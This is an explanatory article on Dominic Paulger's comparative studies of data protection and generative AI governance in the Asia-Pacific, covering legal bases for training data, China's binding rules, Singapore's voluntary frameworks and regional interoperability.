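# Dominic Paulger's comparative analyses of AI regulation in the Asia-Pacific

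## Who Dominic Paulger is and how he compares laws

Dominic Paulger compares the laws and guidelines that Asia-Pacific governments use to regulate personal data and artificial intelligence (AI). He is Deputy Director for Asia-Pacific and China at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit privacy think tank, and works from its Singapore office. FPF's programme for a July 2026 data festival in Singapore also lists him under that title. According to his FPF staff page, *Dominic Paulger*, he joined from Amazon Web Services, where he developed advocacy positions and briefing material for policymakers on data and the digital economy in Asia. He had also been a research assistant to Clarisse Girot at the Asian Business Law Institute (ABLI), a Singapore non-profit that promotes the convergence of business laws across Asia, where he contributed to a study of cross-border data transfers. He has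 a law degree from Singapore Management University and a B.A. from King's College London.

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) opened its Asia-Pacific office in 2021 under Girot, and Josh Lee Kok Thong has run it since July 2022. Companies and foundations fund FPF's work. FPF thanks its "corporate and foundation supporters" in its *Annual Report 2021* (2022), and its support page lists the benefits at each level. Start-ups and non-profits can join for $10,000, and a seat on the advisory board costs $25,000. At $50,000, FPF staff can advise on a supporter's internal programmes or review its products. At $100,000 or more, FPF's leaders offer strategic guidance on public policy. The highest level includes free membership of an Asia Pacific council.

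FPF describes its analysis as independent and objective, but businesses subject to data protection law help fund its comparisons of those laws. Some of Paulger's recommendations, such as more consistent rules across borders and less reliance on consent, would also benefit multinational companies. That does not make the recommendations wrong, and regulators have voiced some of the same complaints. For example, New Zealand's privacy commissioner wrote in 2019 that click-to-consent mechanisms were "not good enough anymore".

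### What he wrote, and what he did not

Paulger is listed as the sole author of his two long studies. In *Balancing Organizational Accountability and Privacy Self-Management in Asia-Pacific*, Paulger (2022) compared the grounds on which 14 jurisdictions let organisations process personal data: Australia, China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Japan, Macau, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. ABLI and FPF had already published a report on each jurisdiction, drawing on local lawyers and academics, and Paulger's comparison builds on those reports. He and Girot co-wrote two pages of the comparison, on the need for more consistent rules.

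*Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (Paulger, 2024) covers Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or other content in response to a prompt. Several of Paulger's colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) reviewed the text, and two of them also contributed to it. FPF launched the report in May 2024 with the South Korean law firm Lee & Ko. Speakers at the launch included a South Korean vice minister of science and the vice chairman of the country's data protection authority, according to FPF's *New Report Examines Generative AI Governance Frameworks Across the Asia-Pacific Region* (2024).

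Paulger's shorter texts are harder to attribute to him alone. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) lists its 2025 post *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* among his posts. The post compares Japan's AI statute with the AI laws of the EU and South Korea, and acknowledges two interns, Darren Ang and James Jerin Akash, for help with the first draft. He is the third of three authors on *Making Sense of Vietnam's Latest Data Protection and Governance Regime* (Shivhare, Lee and Paulger, 2025), which analyses Vietnam's new personal data law and its law on data in general. FPF published this brief in December 2025 and updated it in January 2026 because the Vietnamese government had issued the implementing decree on 31 December.

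The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) has also published related analyses that Paulger did not write. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, a 2025 post, thanks him and two others for their contributions but does not list him as an author. FPF's posts on China's generative AI rules are by two guests, Yirong Sun of New York University and Jingxian Zeng of the University of Hong Kong. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* covers the draft of April 2023, and *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* covers the final text. A notice on each post attributes the opinions to the guests alone. Paulger's own reading of the Chinese rules is in his 2024 report.

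He has also published some smaller pieces, including an event report on data sovereignty with his then colleague Hunter Dorwart (August 2022) and an article on Singapore's governance of online platforms, which AsiaGlobal Online's page *Dominic Paulger* dates to June 2023. The page *Dominic Paulger* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists a 2023 summary of rules on cross-border data transfers among his notable publications.

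Paulger appears to have published no separate study of India, though it is one of the 14 jurisdictions in the 2022 review. His colleagues otherwise cover the country. Malavika Raghavan wrote FPF's 2022 post on the failure of India's draft data protection bill, and Bilal Mohamed is now FPF's policy manager for India. Paulger also seems to have no signed study of the AI guidance of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. His signed work on Vietnam's AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, amounts to a few paragraphs near the end of the Vietnam brief. The January update of that brief is his only known signed text from 2026, and it was still the newest post on his staff page in June.

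### The concepts behind the comparisons

Data protection law governs how organisations may collect, use and disclose information about identifiable people. The data protection authorities that enforce it include the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) in South Korea, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) in Japan and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) in Singapore. None of these laws was written for AI, but they apply whenever a company trains a model on data about people or a user types such data into a chatbot. Much of Paulger's work on AI starts from that fact. Paulger argues that, without binding rules made for generative AI, existing laws that apply to every technology are the main source of legal duties.

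A legal basis is a ground on which the law permits an organisation to process personal data. Consent is the most familiar. Another is the performance of a contract, as when a shop uses a customer's address to deliver a parcel. A third, legitimate interests, lets an organisation process personal data without consent if its own interest outweighs the effect on the person. The organisation must make that assessment itself and be ready to defend it. Most of the laws also give stricter protection to sensitive personal data, such as health data.

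Soft law consists of guidelines and principles that no one is legally bound to follow, though a company that ignores them may annoy a regulator or lose a customer. Binding law creates duties that the state can enforce, usually with orders or fines. Paulger uses the word "governance" for both, so he can compare a voluntary Singaporean framework with a Chinese regulation. A binding law can also resemble soft law. Japan's AI statute is a binding act of parliament, but the only direct duty it places on businesses is to "endeavor to cooperate" with the government, and it contains no penalties.

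Many of these texts divide responsibility between the developer, which builds an AI system, and the deployer, which offers or uses it in a product or service. Paulger uses "fragmentation" to describe rules that overlap, diverge or conflict, within a country or between countries. He usually proposes interoperability as the remedy. Under this approach, rules can differ as long as a company can meet them all together, which requires less of governments than adopting identical laws.

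Paulger mostly compares laws with European ones. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives organisations a range of legal bases for processing personal data, including legitimate interests, and independent authorities in each member state enforce it. Shivhare and colleagues chose it as the comparator for Vietnam because many companies use it as their global frame of reference. For AI statutes, the comparator is the EU's AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI, applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems and mainly requires transparency for many of the rest.

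Using EU law as the benchmark is practical for a compliance officer whose company already follows it. But it also tends to define Asian laws by the European features they have or lack. Japan has no risk categories, South Korea bans no uses of AI, and Vietnam has no legitimate interests basis. These descriptions are accurate, but they leave less room for features with no European counterpart. The Vietnam brief does make some room for them, describing a data law that treats data as a national asset and the Ministry of Public Security's role as regulator.

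### How the method works

Paulger asks the same questions of each legal text, compares the answers and then looks for common ground. The 2022 review is the clearest example. For each jurisdiction, he lists the relevant laws, regulations and official guidelines, then asks whether the law recognises consent, whether it offers alternatives to consent, and for which activities. Splitting "processing" into collection, use and disclosure matters because the answer can differ between them, and a single yes-or-no column for consent would hide the difference. In China and South Korea, for example, as he read the laws in 2022, consent was one of several legal bases for collecting and using data but the only one for disclosing it.

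The 2024 report covers policy as well as law. For each of the five jurisdictions, Paulger asks who has issued rules or guidance on generative AI, what legal force they have, how they divide responsibility, which risks they name and which measures they recommend. A second part identifies existing laws that may already apply, and a long appendix summarises the documents country by country, so readers can check a general statement against its source. The post on Japan has a table that compares the three AI statutes on 11 criteria, such as definitions, scope, enforcement and support for innovation.

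ABLI exists to promote legal convergence, and it chose consent as the subject of the 2022 project because the companies, lawyers and regulators in its network named it as an area most in need of coherence. The review therefore looks for "connecting points" between laws that differ in structure and philosophy. Explaining why Vietnam and New Zealand protect privacy for different reasons would have required different questions about the same statutes.

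### What the method can and cannot show

This kind of comparison is useful for showing what a text permits, requires or leaves out, and where small changes could bring two texts closer together. A company can use it to see which countries need further study. Its reliability depends on what went into the table, and Paulger is open about most of the restrictions on the table's contents.

The 2022 review covers private organisations and leaves out sensitive personal data and the special rules for sectors such as banking, health and telecommunications. It could not really leave out sensitive data for India, because the Indian rules then in force applied only to data they classed as sensitive. Paulger supplemented the Indian entry with a draft bill published the same month as the review, and based the Vietnamese entry on a draft decree. Vietnam has since replaced that draft with a decree in 2023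 and a full statute in 2026. The review lists Vietnam among six jurisdictions where consent is one of several equal legal bases. Shivhare and colleagues write that consent is the default under the present regime, with few alternatives. The difference may come partly from the new text and partly from how each work judges whether legal bases are "equal".

Translation is another weak point. The 2022 review uses unofficial English versions where no current official one exists, and the posts on Japan and South Korea rely on machine translation, with a warning that it may contain errors. A single verb can change what a statute requires. In the post on South Korea, the conclusion that companies need not assess the impact of their riskier systems is based on the words "shall endeavor to conduct". If the software had dropped "endeavor to", the comparison would have presented a voluntary step as a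 duty.

For the 2024 report, Paulger also drew on two closed roundtables, one held in Singapore with the PDPC in July 2023 and one held online that October. Both followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. *FPF at Singapore PDP Week 2023*, an account by Pang, Guañuna and colleagues that Paulger co-edited, gives some details of the first. More than 80 people attended. The seven who opened the discussion were three employees of Microsoft, Google and Meta, two regulators, a lawyer in private practice and an academic. Participants generally preferred to build on existing principles step by step rather than enact binding rules. The report says that the roundtables informed it, but because of the confidentiality rule, outsiders can't trace any one recommendation to a company or a regulator.

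The same report leaves out intellectual property, competition, labour, environmental questions and the public sector. Leaving out intellectual property is a large omission for generative AI, because a developer can learn from Paulger whether data protection law prevents them from collecting a set of web pages, but not whether copyright does.

Results also depend on how detailed the comparison is. Paulger found that his five jurisdictions broadly agree on the main risks of generative AI and on some of the remedies. *Navigating Governance Paradigms* (Luna, Tan and colleagues, 2024) compared concrete governance processes across several regions and found only one common to all the approaches. The two studies cover different places, so one does not refute the other. But governments can agree that bias is a danger and still ask developers to address it in different ways, and such agreement saves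 a company little work.

A statute's practical effect is the hardest thing to learn from its text. The 2022 review covers practice only where an authority has published its interpretation, and refers readers to the 14 country reports for the rest. South Korea's AI law shows how much practical effect can matter. The statute requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in the country, and FPF's post noted in 2025 that the thresholds had not yet been set. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* reports that the duty applies only to companies with annual revenue above 1 trillion won (about $750 million), AI revenue above 10 billion won or more than a million users in South Korea. The article calls the framework "largely an empty shell". That is one commentator's verdict, but the thresholds alone exempt most foreign firms from a duty that looks general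 in a table of the statute's provisions.

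## When personal data may be used to train AI

A developer that trains a model on personal data needs a legal basis under every data protection law that applies to it. FPF launched Paulger's review of legal bases on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Paulger did not write the review with generative AI in mind, but his later analysis of training data builds on its explanation of why companies default to consent and why they should do so less.

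### The case for relying less on consent

Consent is the only legal basis that all 14 jurisdictions accept for every kind of personal data and every activity. All 14 also let organisations process data without consent to protect someone's life or health, as Paulger's colleague Josh Lee notes in *Comparing "Consent" Rules in General Data Protection Laws across Asia-Pacific*, but that does not help a company that wants to train a chatbot. Paulger and Girot argue that companies working across borders therefore see consent as the easiest or safest choice. Many ask for it even where the law does not require it, partly because the consent form also proves that they notified the customer.

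A company that relies on consent everywhere still faces different rules across jurisdictions. Paulger found no condition for valid consent that all 14 jurisdictions share equally. For example, some authorities accept consent inferred from a person's conduct, while others reject it.

Consent may also protect people less than it appears to. When Singapore's PDPC reviewed its law in 2017, it listed information overload, consent fatigue and the passive collection of data on a scale that people cannot anticipate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Event Report*, Leandro Aguirre, a deputy commissioner at the Philippine regulator, said at the review's launch that his agency first concentrated on consent because it was easy to understand and seemed to give people control. The agency then found that companies were overusing consent and leaving customers to judge whether the processing was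 acceptable.

The other legal bases are mostly too narrow to replace consent. Lee counts 26 alternatives across the 14 laws, a third of which exist in only one jurisdiction. Many cover a single situation, such as an emergency or a legal obligation. Paulger therefore favours legitimate interests. This basis can cover almost any lawful purpose, but it requires the organisation to reduce the risks to the person where necessary.

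Paulger argues that most of the region is already close to this model. In 2022, six of the 14 jurisdictions had an express legitimate interests basis: Indonesia, Macau, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. He counts Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand as having something similar, because companies there can use data without consent for a lawful purpose connected with their business. Including these four makes the region look more uniform than it is, because their laws do not set out a full test for weighing the company's interest against the person's, which is the main protection that legitimate interests offers.

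Paulger does not propose abolishing consent. His main recommendations are:

- Keep consent as one legal basis among several, and reserve its strictest form for sensitive, unexpected or high-risk processing, as Canadian guidance does.
- Accept lighter forms of consent where the person's agreement is obvious. In an example from the PDPC, a spa customer who hands over a credit card agrees to the payment. Paulger adds that this kind of consent should not extend to marketing.
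- Keep the existing alternatives, and consider adding legitimate interests where the law lacks it.
- Agree on regional guidelines for using legitimate interests. In 2022 only the Philippines and Singapore had explained how to carry out the assessment.

In a 2019 report that Paulger discusses, Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, recommended requiring consent by default, given through a clear affirmative act, to give individuals more control. It rejected a legitimate interests basis because the term was broad and flexible enough to create uncertainty. Under such a basis, the company decides whether its own interest should prevail, and the person may have no chance to refuse.

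Paulger argues that consent should remain where people can make a meaningful choice, and that elsewhere a right to opt out can be one of the safeguards. Aguirre added that a company is better placed than its customers to assess the effects of its processing. His point is persuasive for AI training, which few customers could evaluate from a privacy notice. But he also said that his agency would recommend prosecution only for gross negligence, so a company that honestly misjudges the balance might face no penalty.

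### Training a model on web pages

In the 2024 report, Paulger applies these questions to a developer that trains a model on a web crawl, a collection of automatically copied web pages. One such collection, Common Crawl, has grown since 2008 and is the source of several widely used training datasets. Consent is impractical because the developer cannot identify everyone whose data appears in the pages and cannot contact most of those it can identify. It needs another legal basis, and the five laws offer different ones.

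| Jurisdiction | Express ground for public data | Legitimate interests | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No | No | Consent required; no exception generally fits training |
| China | Yes, with limits | No | Consent required; no alternative fits training |
| Japan | Yes | No | Consent required, with exceptions for some public data and joint academic research |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No general consent requirement |
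| South Korea | No | Yes | Consent required; no alternative fits training |

Singapore's law is the easiest to satisfy. The data only has to be public when the developer collects it, and the developer doesn't have to check later whether it is still public. The developer can also rely on legitimate interests if it assesses the risks and takes reasonable steps to address them.

South Korean law has no express ground for using public data, so a developer would have to argue that its interest clearly outweighs the rights of the people concerned. Paulger expected companies to hesitate without guidance from the regulator, the PIPC. In July 2024, two months after his report, the PIPC published a guide that accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis for training on public data.

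In Australia, a developer must show that the data is reasonably necessary for its business, that it collects the data lawfully and fairly, and that collecting it directly from each person would be unreasonable or impracticable. The last condition is probably easy to meet for a crawl of millions of pages. Sensitive data is harder, because the developer would need consent for it and a crawl will almost certainly pick some up.

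China's law lets companies process public data "to a reasonable extent" if the person disclosed it or someone else did so lawfully. But the company needs consent if the person expressly refuses or the processing may significantly affect their rights and interests. Paulger doubts that a developer could rule out such an effect. A developer must choose its legal basis before training, when it cannot know what the model will output about any particular person. In April 2023, for example, the *Washington Post* reported that ChatGPT had falsely linked a law professor to a sexual harassment accusation and cited a *Post* article that did not exist. The legal basis for processing public data does not cover sensitive data.

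Paulger thought developers would have little difficulty in Japan, because the law seemed to require only that the data be public. But according to his own summary of the provision, sensitive data is covered only if it was published by the person concerned, a public body, an academic institution or another approved source. A stranger's blog post about someone's illness would not obviously qualify. Japan's exception for academic research is also narrow, because a business has to work with an academic institution and pursue research as at least part of its purpose.

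### Prompts, existing datasets and erasure

Consent is more practical when the data comes from users' prompts, because the company already has a relationship with the people typing them. Paulger reports that authorities in Italy, Japan and South Korea all made decisions on ChatGPT, and that the authorities that addressed prompts stressed informed consent and a right to opt out of training. In a preliminary order, the Italian authority also rejected the argument that OpenAI needed the data to perform its contract with users. A leak of user data in March prompted the South Korean decision of July 2023.

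These decisions protect the person who writes the prompt more directly than the people mentioned in it. If a user asks a chatbot to summarise a colleague's medical report, the user's consent does not count as the colleague's.

A company may want to train a model on data it already holds for another purpose. Paulger writes that the original consent may be enough if training falls within that purpose or is closely related to it. Otherwise the company must get new consent, find another legal basis or anonymise the data. Australia allows a related use without new consent if the person would reasonably expect it. Singapore lets companies use personal data to improve or develop products if they need it in identifiable form and a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate.

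A developer with a valid legal basis for using personal data may still have to deal with later requests to correct or delete it. All five laws give people a right to correct their data, and those of China, Japan and South Korea also give a right to erasure. A developer can delete a web page from a dataset, but a model already trained on the page may still reproduce parts of it. Paulger describes a Californian artist who found photographs from her private medical records in a dataset used to train several image models. Removing the photographs from the dataset would not by itself change those models.

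### What later laws changed

Singapore clarified its existing rules in March 2024, when the PDPC issued advisory guidelines on personal data in AI systems that make recommendations or decisions. The guidelines explain how a company can use the exceptions for business improvement and research to develop such systems without consent, and encourage it to anonymise data where possible. This supports Paulger's view that guidance can achieve much of what a new law would. But the guidelines were not written for generative AI, so they are less useful to the developer with the web crawl.

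South Korea has gone further, with an exception that will let organisations reuse lawfully collected data for AI without new consent if the PIPC approves. The Future of Privacy Forum described a proposed exception for AI training in its 2025 post on the country's AI statute. The National Assembly passed a version of it on 20 August 2026, and it takes effect six months after promulgation, according to the PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026).

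The law firm BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026) sets out the conditions. It must be difficult to develop the AI with anonymised data or with pseudonymised data, in which codes replace direct identifiers such as names. The organisation needs strong safeguards, and the risk of unjustified harm to people's interests must be clearly low. The purpose must include serving the public interest, protecting people's interests or benefiting society. The proposal that FPF described also listed "fostering AI innovation" as a purpose, but BKL's account of the final text does not.

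The PIPC can also lift the usual restrictions on sensitive data for an approved project. That partly fills the gap Paulger found in 2024. But the exception covers new uses of data an organisation already holds lawfully, and BKL advises that new collection needs separate analysis. A developer planning a web crawl would still need another basis for collecting the pages.

Kyoungsic Min, in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, objects that the amendment moves the decision from accountable companies to the regulator, and asks who will supervise the regulator. The law does require the PIPC to publish the applicant's name, the main issues it reviewed and a summary of any risk assessment. But publication comes after the decision, so it gives the people whose data is involved no say beforehand.

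Japan chose a different exception, which its parliament added to the data protection law in July 2026. Most of the amendments must take effect by 17 July 2028. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) explains that companies will be able to share personal data without consent if the sole purpose is "statistical creation", which includes AI training. The activity must be low-risk and appear in the regulator's rules. Companies must publish information about the use, and recipients may not pass the data on.

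One Asia Lawyers' *Overview and Key Points of the Cabinet Decision on Amendments* (2026) notes that the bill would also let companies acquire sensitive data that is already public, without consent, for AI development that counts as statistical work. This would help with the stranger's blog post about an illness, which the older exception did not clearly cover. Much depends on the regulator's rules, because a chatbot that answers questions about named people looks less like a statistical product than a traffic prediction model does.

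The amendment also gives Japan's regulator its first power to impose financial penalties directly. The regulator can use this power only if several conditions are met, including that there was significant harm, more than 1,000 people were affected and the company was paid for the unlawful conduct. The news service MLex reported that heavy lobbying by industry had shaped the bill, and that experts disagreed about whether it would strengthen or constrain the regulator.

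India and Vietnam have continued to rely more heavily on consent. When Paulger reviewed India in 2022, a draft bill would have allowed processing without consent for fair and reasonable purposes set by regulation, after considering whether the company's interests outweighed the harm. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 instead lists nine "legitimate uses" that do not require consent, and Josh Lee notes that it has no legitimate interests basis.

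The Indian Act is more permissive about public data. It does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. A developer could therefore train on a person's public blog without a legal basis under the Act. The Act would usually still cover a newspaper article about the same person. The implementing rules of November 2025 gave organisations 18 months to prepare for most of their duties.

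Vietnam's law, in force since January 2026, is harder for developers. Shivhare and colleagues explain that each purpose needs its own consent and that the main exceptions are for emergencies, state functions and contracts. None of these clearly covers web crawling, although the law allows for further exceptions. Its implementing decree also classifies location data and records of behaviour on social networks as sensitive.

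Vietnam also allows organisations to use personal data in AI only where necessary, and requires them to tell people about automated processing and explain how the algorithm works. Businesses that provide data processing services, including the use of personal data in AI, need a licence. To get one, they must put a Vietnamese citizen who lives permanently in the country in charge of the data processing department.

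### Are the laws converging?

Japan, Singapore and South Korea are all making it easier to develop AI without asking each person for consent, but on different legal bases. Suppose a company wants to train a speech model on recordings of its customers' calls. In Singapore, it could assess for itself whether the business improvement exception applies. In South Korea, it could ask the Personal Information Protection Commission for approval under a new exception. In Japan, it could share the recordings with an AI developer if the regulator's rules cover that kind of training. In Vietnam, it would probably have to ask the customers for consent again.

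Australia may move closer to Paulger's preferred model without adopting its name. In August 2026 the government published a draft bill with a general "fair and reasonable" test for handling personal data, as the law firm Hamilton Locke's *Avoiding the regulatory whack-a-mole* explains. Paulger wrote in 2022 that the difference between such a test and legitimate interests might not matter in practice. It is less clear whether the test would protect people better than the present law. The privacy consultants Crompton and Shao (2026) were undecided about whether the new framework as a whole was stronger or weaker.

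Girot predicted at the 2022 launch that few other jurisdictions in the region would adopt legitimate interests soon, and that companies would change their practices only once a "critical mass" of jurisdictions had similar alternatives to consent. The new laws in India and Vietnam support her prediction, as does Japan's choice of a narrower exception. South Korea may yet change more, since the PIPC held a public consultation on wider reforms in August. *South Korea seeks reform of privacy framework to adapt to AI* (Wooyoung Lee, 2026) reports that the PIPC now considers its consent-based approach increasingly ill-suited to AI.

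## Voluntary guidance and binding rules for generative AI

Data protection law applies to generative AI only where a system handles personal data, so governments have also issued rules and guidance for generative AI itself. In his 2024 report, Paulger compared these responses in five jurisdictions by whether each is binding, whether it distinguishes developers from deployers, and which agency issued it. The table shows the responses as of May 2024.

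| Jurisdiction | Main response | Developers and deployers | Leading agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Public consultation, expert reports and online safety guidance | Grouped as "service providers" in the online safety guidance | Industry department; eSafety Commissioner |
| China | Binding regulations | Mostly grouped as "service providers" | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Japan | Voluntary guidelines linked to its work in the G7 | Clearly separated | Economy ministry; PPC |
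| Singapore | Consultation and voluntary frameworks | Separated to some extent | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) |
| South Korea | A general AI bill, plus privacy guidance and enforcement | Not classified | Science ministry; PIPC |

South Korea's science ministry was preparing the bill while the PIPC issued privacy guidance and fined OpenAI over ChatGPT.

Japan and China divide responsibility differently between a model's developer and the company that deploys it. If a bank builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model, Japan's guidelines address the developer and the bank separately. China's 2023 rules give the bank, as the "service provider", duties covering both the training data and the chatbot's answers, even though the bank did not train the model. However, China's earlier rules on synthetic media give "technical supporters" some duties of their own, such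 as keeping training data secure.

Singapore's AI frameworks are voluntary, but some of the law that applies to AI there is binding. In *Content Concentration*, an article written in a personal capacity, Paulger (2023) described Singapore as largely hands-off towards online platforms except on content. He attributed this approach to the country's dependence on foreign investment and its long-standing concern with racial and religious harmony. Singapore's law on online falsehoods lets the government order a platform to publish a correction or block access, with fines of up to S$1 million for refusing. Such an order could cover a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person.

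### China's binding rules

China regulates generative AI through several narrow instruments rather than one general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Deep Synthesis Regulations (in force since January 2023) and the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (in force since August 2023). In February 2024, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards body, added a technical standard. The appendix to Paulger's report sets out the duties in all three.

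The Deep Synthesis Regulations cover online services that use AI to generate or edit text, voices, images or virtual scenes. Providers must verify their users' identities, review content and report illegal material to the authorities. A service that edits people's faces or voices needs their consent. Providers must watermark the content users make and add a prominent label if it might mislead people, as a cloned voice or a swapped face could. No one may remove or hide the watermark. App stores must check that a service has completed its security assessment and filings.

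The Interim Measures cover generative AI systems from training to use. Providers must take data and models from legal sources, respect intellectual property, have a legal basis for using personal data and work to improve the accuracy and diversity of the training data. They must also train data annotators and check samples of their work. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, retrain or adjust the model and report the matter.

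Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise the public must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms under China's separate rules on recommendation algorithms. The CAC can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and the authorities can block foreign services that do not comply.

The TC260 standard attaches numbers to many of these duties:

- A developer should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful.
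- Security assessments use at least 10,000 keywords to check training data and at least 2,000 test questions to check a model's output. They look for 31 types of risk, from discrimination to content that violates "the core values of socialism".
- Users should be able to refuse the use of their prompts for training within four clicks of the main screen.
- A provider should act against a user, for instance by suspending the service, after three illegal or harmful prompts in a row or five in a day.

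The opt-out resembles those in European privacy law, and copyright owners would welcome the check on sources, but the standard also enforces political censorship. Paulger wrote that the stricter duties for influential services show "the paramount priority placed on controlling narratives and information flows". He also warned that overzealous enforcement could hold back research and commercial use.

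### Singapore's voluntary frameworks

Singapore's 2020 Model AI Governance Framework is for companies that have already decided to use AI on a large scale. It advises them on managing data and models, explaining decisions to customers and letting people ask for a review of decisions that affect them. It comes with a self-assessment guide and two volumes of company examples.

In June 2023 IMDA and Aicadium, a Singapore AI company, published a discussion paper on generative AI. They suggested that developers disclose facts about their models in a standard format, like a nutrition label. They also proposed sharing responsibility as cloud computing companies do with their customers. The cloud company typically secures the data centre, while the customer controls who can log in to its own application.

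IMDA opened a testing programme with several large companies in October 2023. Its draft catalogue of evaluations recommends a minimum set of tests before release, covering bias, factual accuracy, toxic output, robustness and data governance.

A draft framework for generative AI followed in January 2024, covering nine areas of work. Six developed the themes of the discussion paper, and the three new ones were incident reporting, security and content provenance (showing where content came from). Under the draft, each party's responsibility would depend on how much control it has over the system. IMDA asked governments to consider updating their laws to address harms that no one foresaw. Singapore published the final framework on 30 May 2024, a week after FPF launched Paulger's report.

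Singapore and China both expect developers to test what a model produces. A Chinese provider that doesn't do this risks losing permission to operate, while a Singaporean company can skip IMDA's tests without breaking any rule, although customers may ask it to explain why.

### What the five governments agree on

Paulger found that policymakers in all five jurisdictions had named the same five risks: factual errors, lack of transparency, inappropriate use of personal data, malicious use, and biased or discriminatory output. They also recommended that organisations adopt internal policies for governing AI and managing its risks, and publish documentation such as model cards, which briefly describe what a model can do, where it fails and how its makers intend people to use it.

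At least four of the five recommended these further measures:

- assessing a system's impact in order to identify and reduce harm
- managing the quality of data to limit bias
- running a privacy programme and publishing a privacy policy
- testing security before release, monitoring the system afterwards and reporting incidents
- marking content as AI-generated

The report is inconsistent about labelling. Its main comparison attributes the recommendation to label to at least four jurisdictions, while its summary and advice to industry call it unanimous. The difference is small, but labelling later became the clearest case of regional agreement.

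The count also gives equal weight to documents of very different status. Chinese providers have a legal duty to be transparent, whereas the Australian government's January 2024 response to its consultation listed ideas from the public without committing to them. Paulger acknowledges that the documents vary too much for a fully like-for-like comparison, but argues that the shared risks and measures could be the basis for making the region's rules interoperable.

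That inference is stronger for some measures than for others. A developer could write one model card and adapt it for five regulators, or use one procedure for reporting security incidents, with different addresses and deadlines. These measures concern how a company works, and governments can accept the same paperwork for different reasons.

Measures on content are harder to share. Australia's eSafety Commissioner is concerned about child abuse material, harassment and non-consensual sexual images. Chinese law also treats content as illegal if it harms the image of the nation. Both governments can list "harmful content" as a risk, but a filter that satisfies the Chinese regulator would block political criticism that an Australian user is free to read. "Misinformation" presents the same problem, because its meaning depends on who decides what is false.

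### The argument against fragmentation

Paulger sees fragmentation within countries, where several laws may apply to the same AI system. He also sees it between countries, because governments have different priorities and the region's institutions for coordinating them are weaker than Europe's. He argues that the resulting costs could discourage companies from investing in useful technology or offering it widely. People could also receive different levels of data protection depending on where they live.

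He makes several recommendations to policymakers:

- Align new rules with international frameworks, such as the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023.
- Use common definitions of terms such as "foundation model", drawing on the work of bodies such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).
- Explain how existing laws, especially data protection laws, apply to generative AI.
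- Have regulators within each country coordinate, and look for overlapping rules as well as gaps.

Paulger again asks for interoperability. Josh Lee used stronger language when the Future of Privacy Forum launched the report, speaking of a "need to harmonize the regulatory fragmentation across the region".

The argument about investment is plausible, but Paulger does not estimate the cost of fragmentation or show that it has kept a product out of a market. He later qualified the argument in his 2025 post on Japan for the Future of Privacy Forum, noting that data, computing power, talent and the ease of doing business also determine where companies invest. He also raised the possibility of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move development to places with lighter rules. That possibility would make differences between countries' rules a concern even if each country's rules were clear.

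Choosing which international model to follow is also difficult. Japan is the only one of the five jurisdictions in the G7, so the other four would have to adopt principles they did not negotiate as members to align with the Hiroshima process. The appendix also summarises an October 2023 US executive order on AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which would have left any country that had copied it aligned with a policy no longer in force.

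Hays (2024), in *Asia's Privacy Regulators Shape AI Policy On The Ground*, treats the region's variety of regulatory approaches as an advantage. Hong Kong's privacy regulator inspected 28 organisations to learn how they used personal data in AI. New Zealand's regulator consulted on rules for biometrics, such as facial recognition, and considered Māori data sovereignty, which a single early template for the region might have left out. Hays, who runs a consultancy in Taipei, argues that governments should share what works through a regional centre of expertise, so that countries with new privacy laws can learn from those with more experience.

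Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argued in the state newspaper *China Daily* in April 2026 for small, targeted rules that governments can adjust, rather than a single overarching design. She still expects China to move towards a more comprehensive framework eventually.

Regulatory experiments help other countries only if someone measures the results, and in the meantime companies have to pay to comply with several sets of rules. But Hays and Paulger disagree less than their different emphases suggest. Governments can try different ways of supervising AI while using the same definitions and accepting the same technical documents. Experimentation and consistency conflict when a government has to give up a rule it values to match other countries.

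### What has happened since May 2024

Paulger wrote that most policymakers in the five jurisdictions did not appear to be planning binding rules for generative AI. He named China as the exception and noted that South Korea planned a general AI law. FPF's website offers a file of the report labelled "2025 Update", but its cover is dated May 2024 and its text describes the South Korean bill as not yet enacted. The National Assembly passed the bill in December 2024.

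By the end of 2026, South Korea had joined China in imposing binding duties on generative AI. Japan had passed an AI law without penalties, while Australia and Singapore still relied mainly on guidance and existing law. Paulger's observation therefore held for three of the five countries, if Japan's law counts as closer to guidance than to regulation. Linklaters' *Five things to know* (2026) describes Asia as slowly moving from voluntary guidance to statutes, although most jurisdictions still use guidelines.

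Paulger has written about the South Korean and Japanese laws but appears to have published nothing under his own name on the developments below, so they are an independent test of his conclusions.

#### Labelling in China and elsewhere

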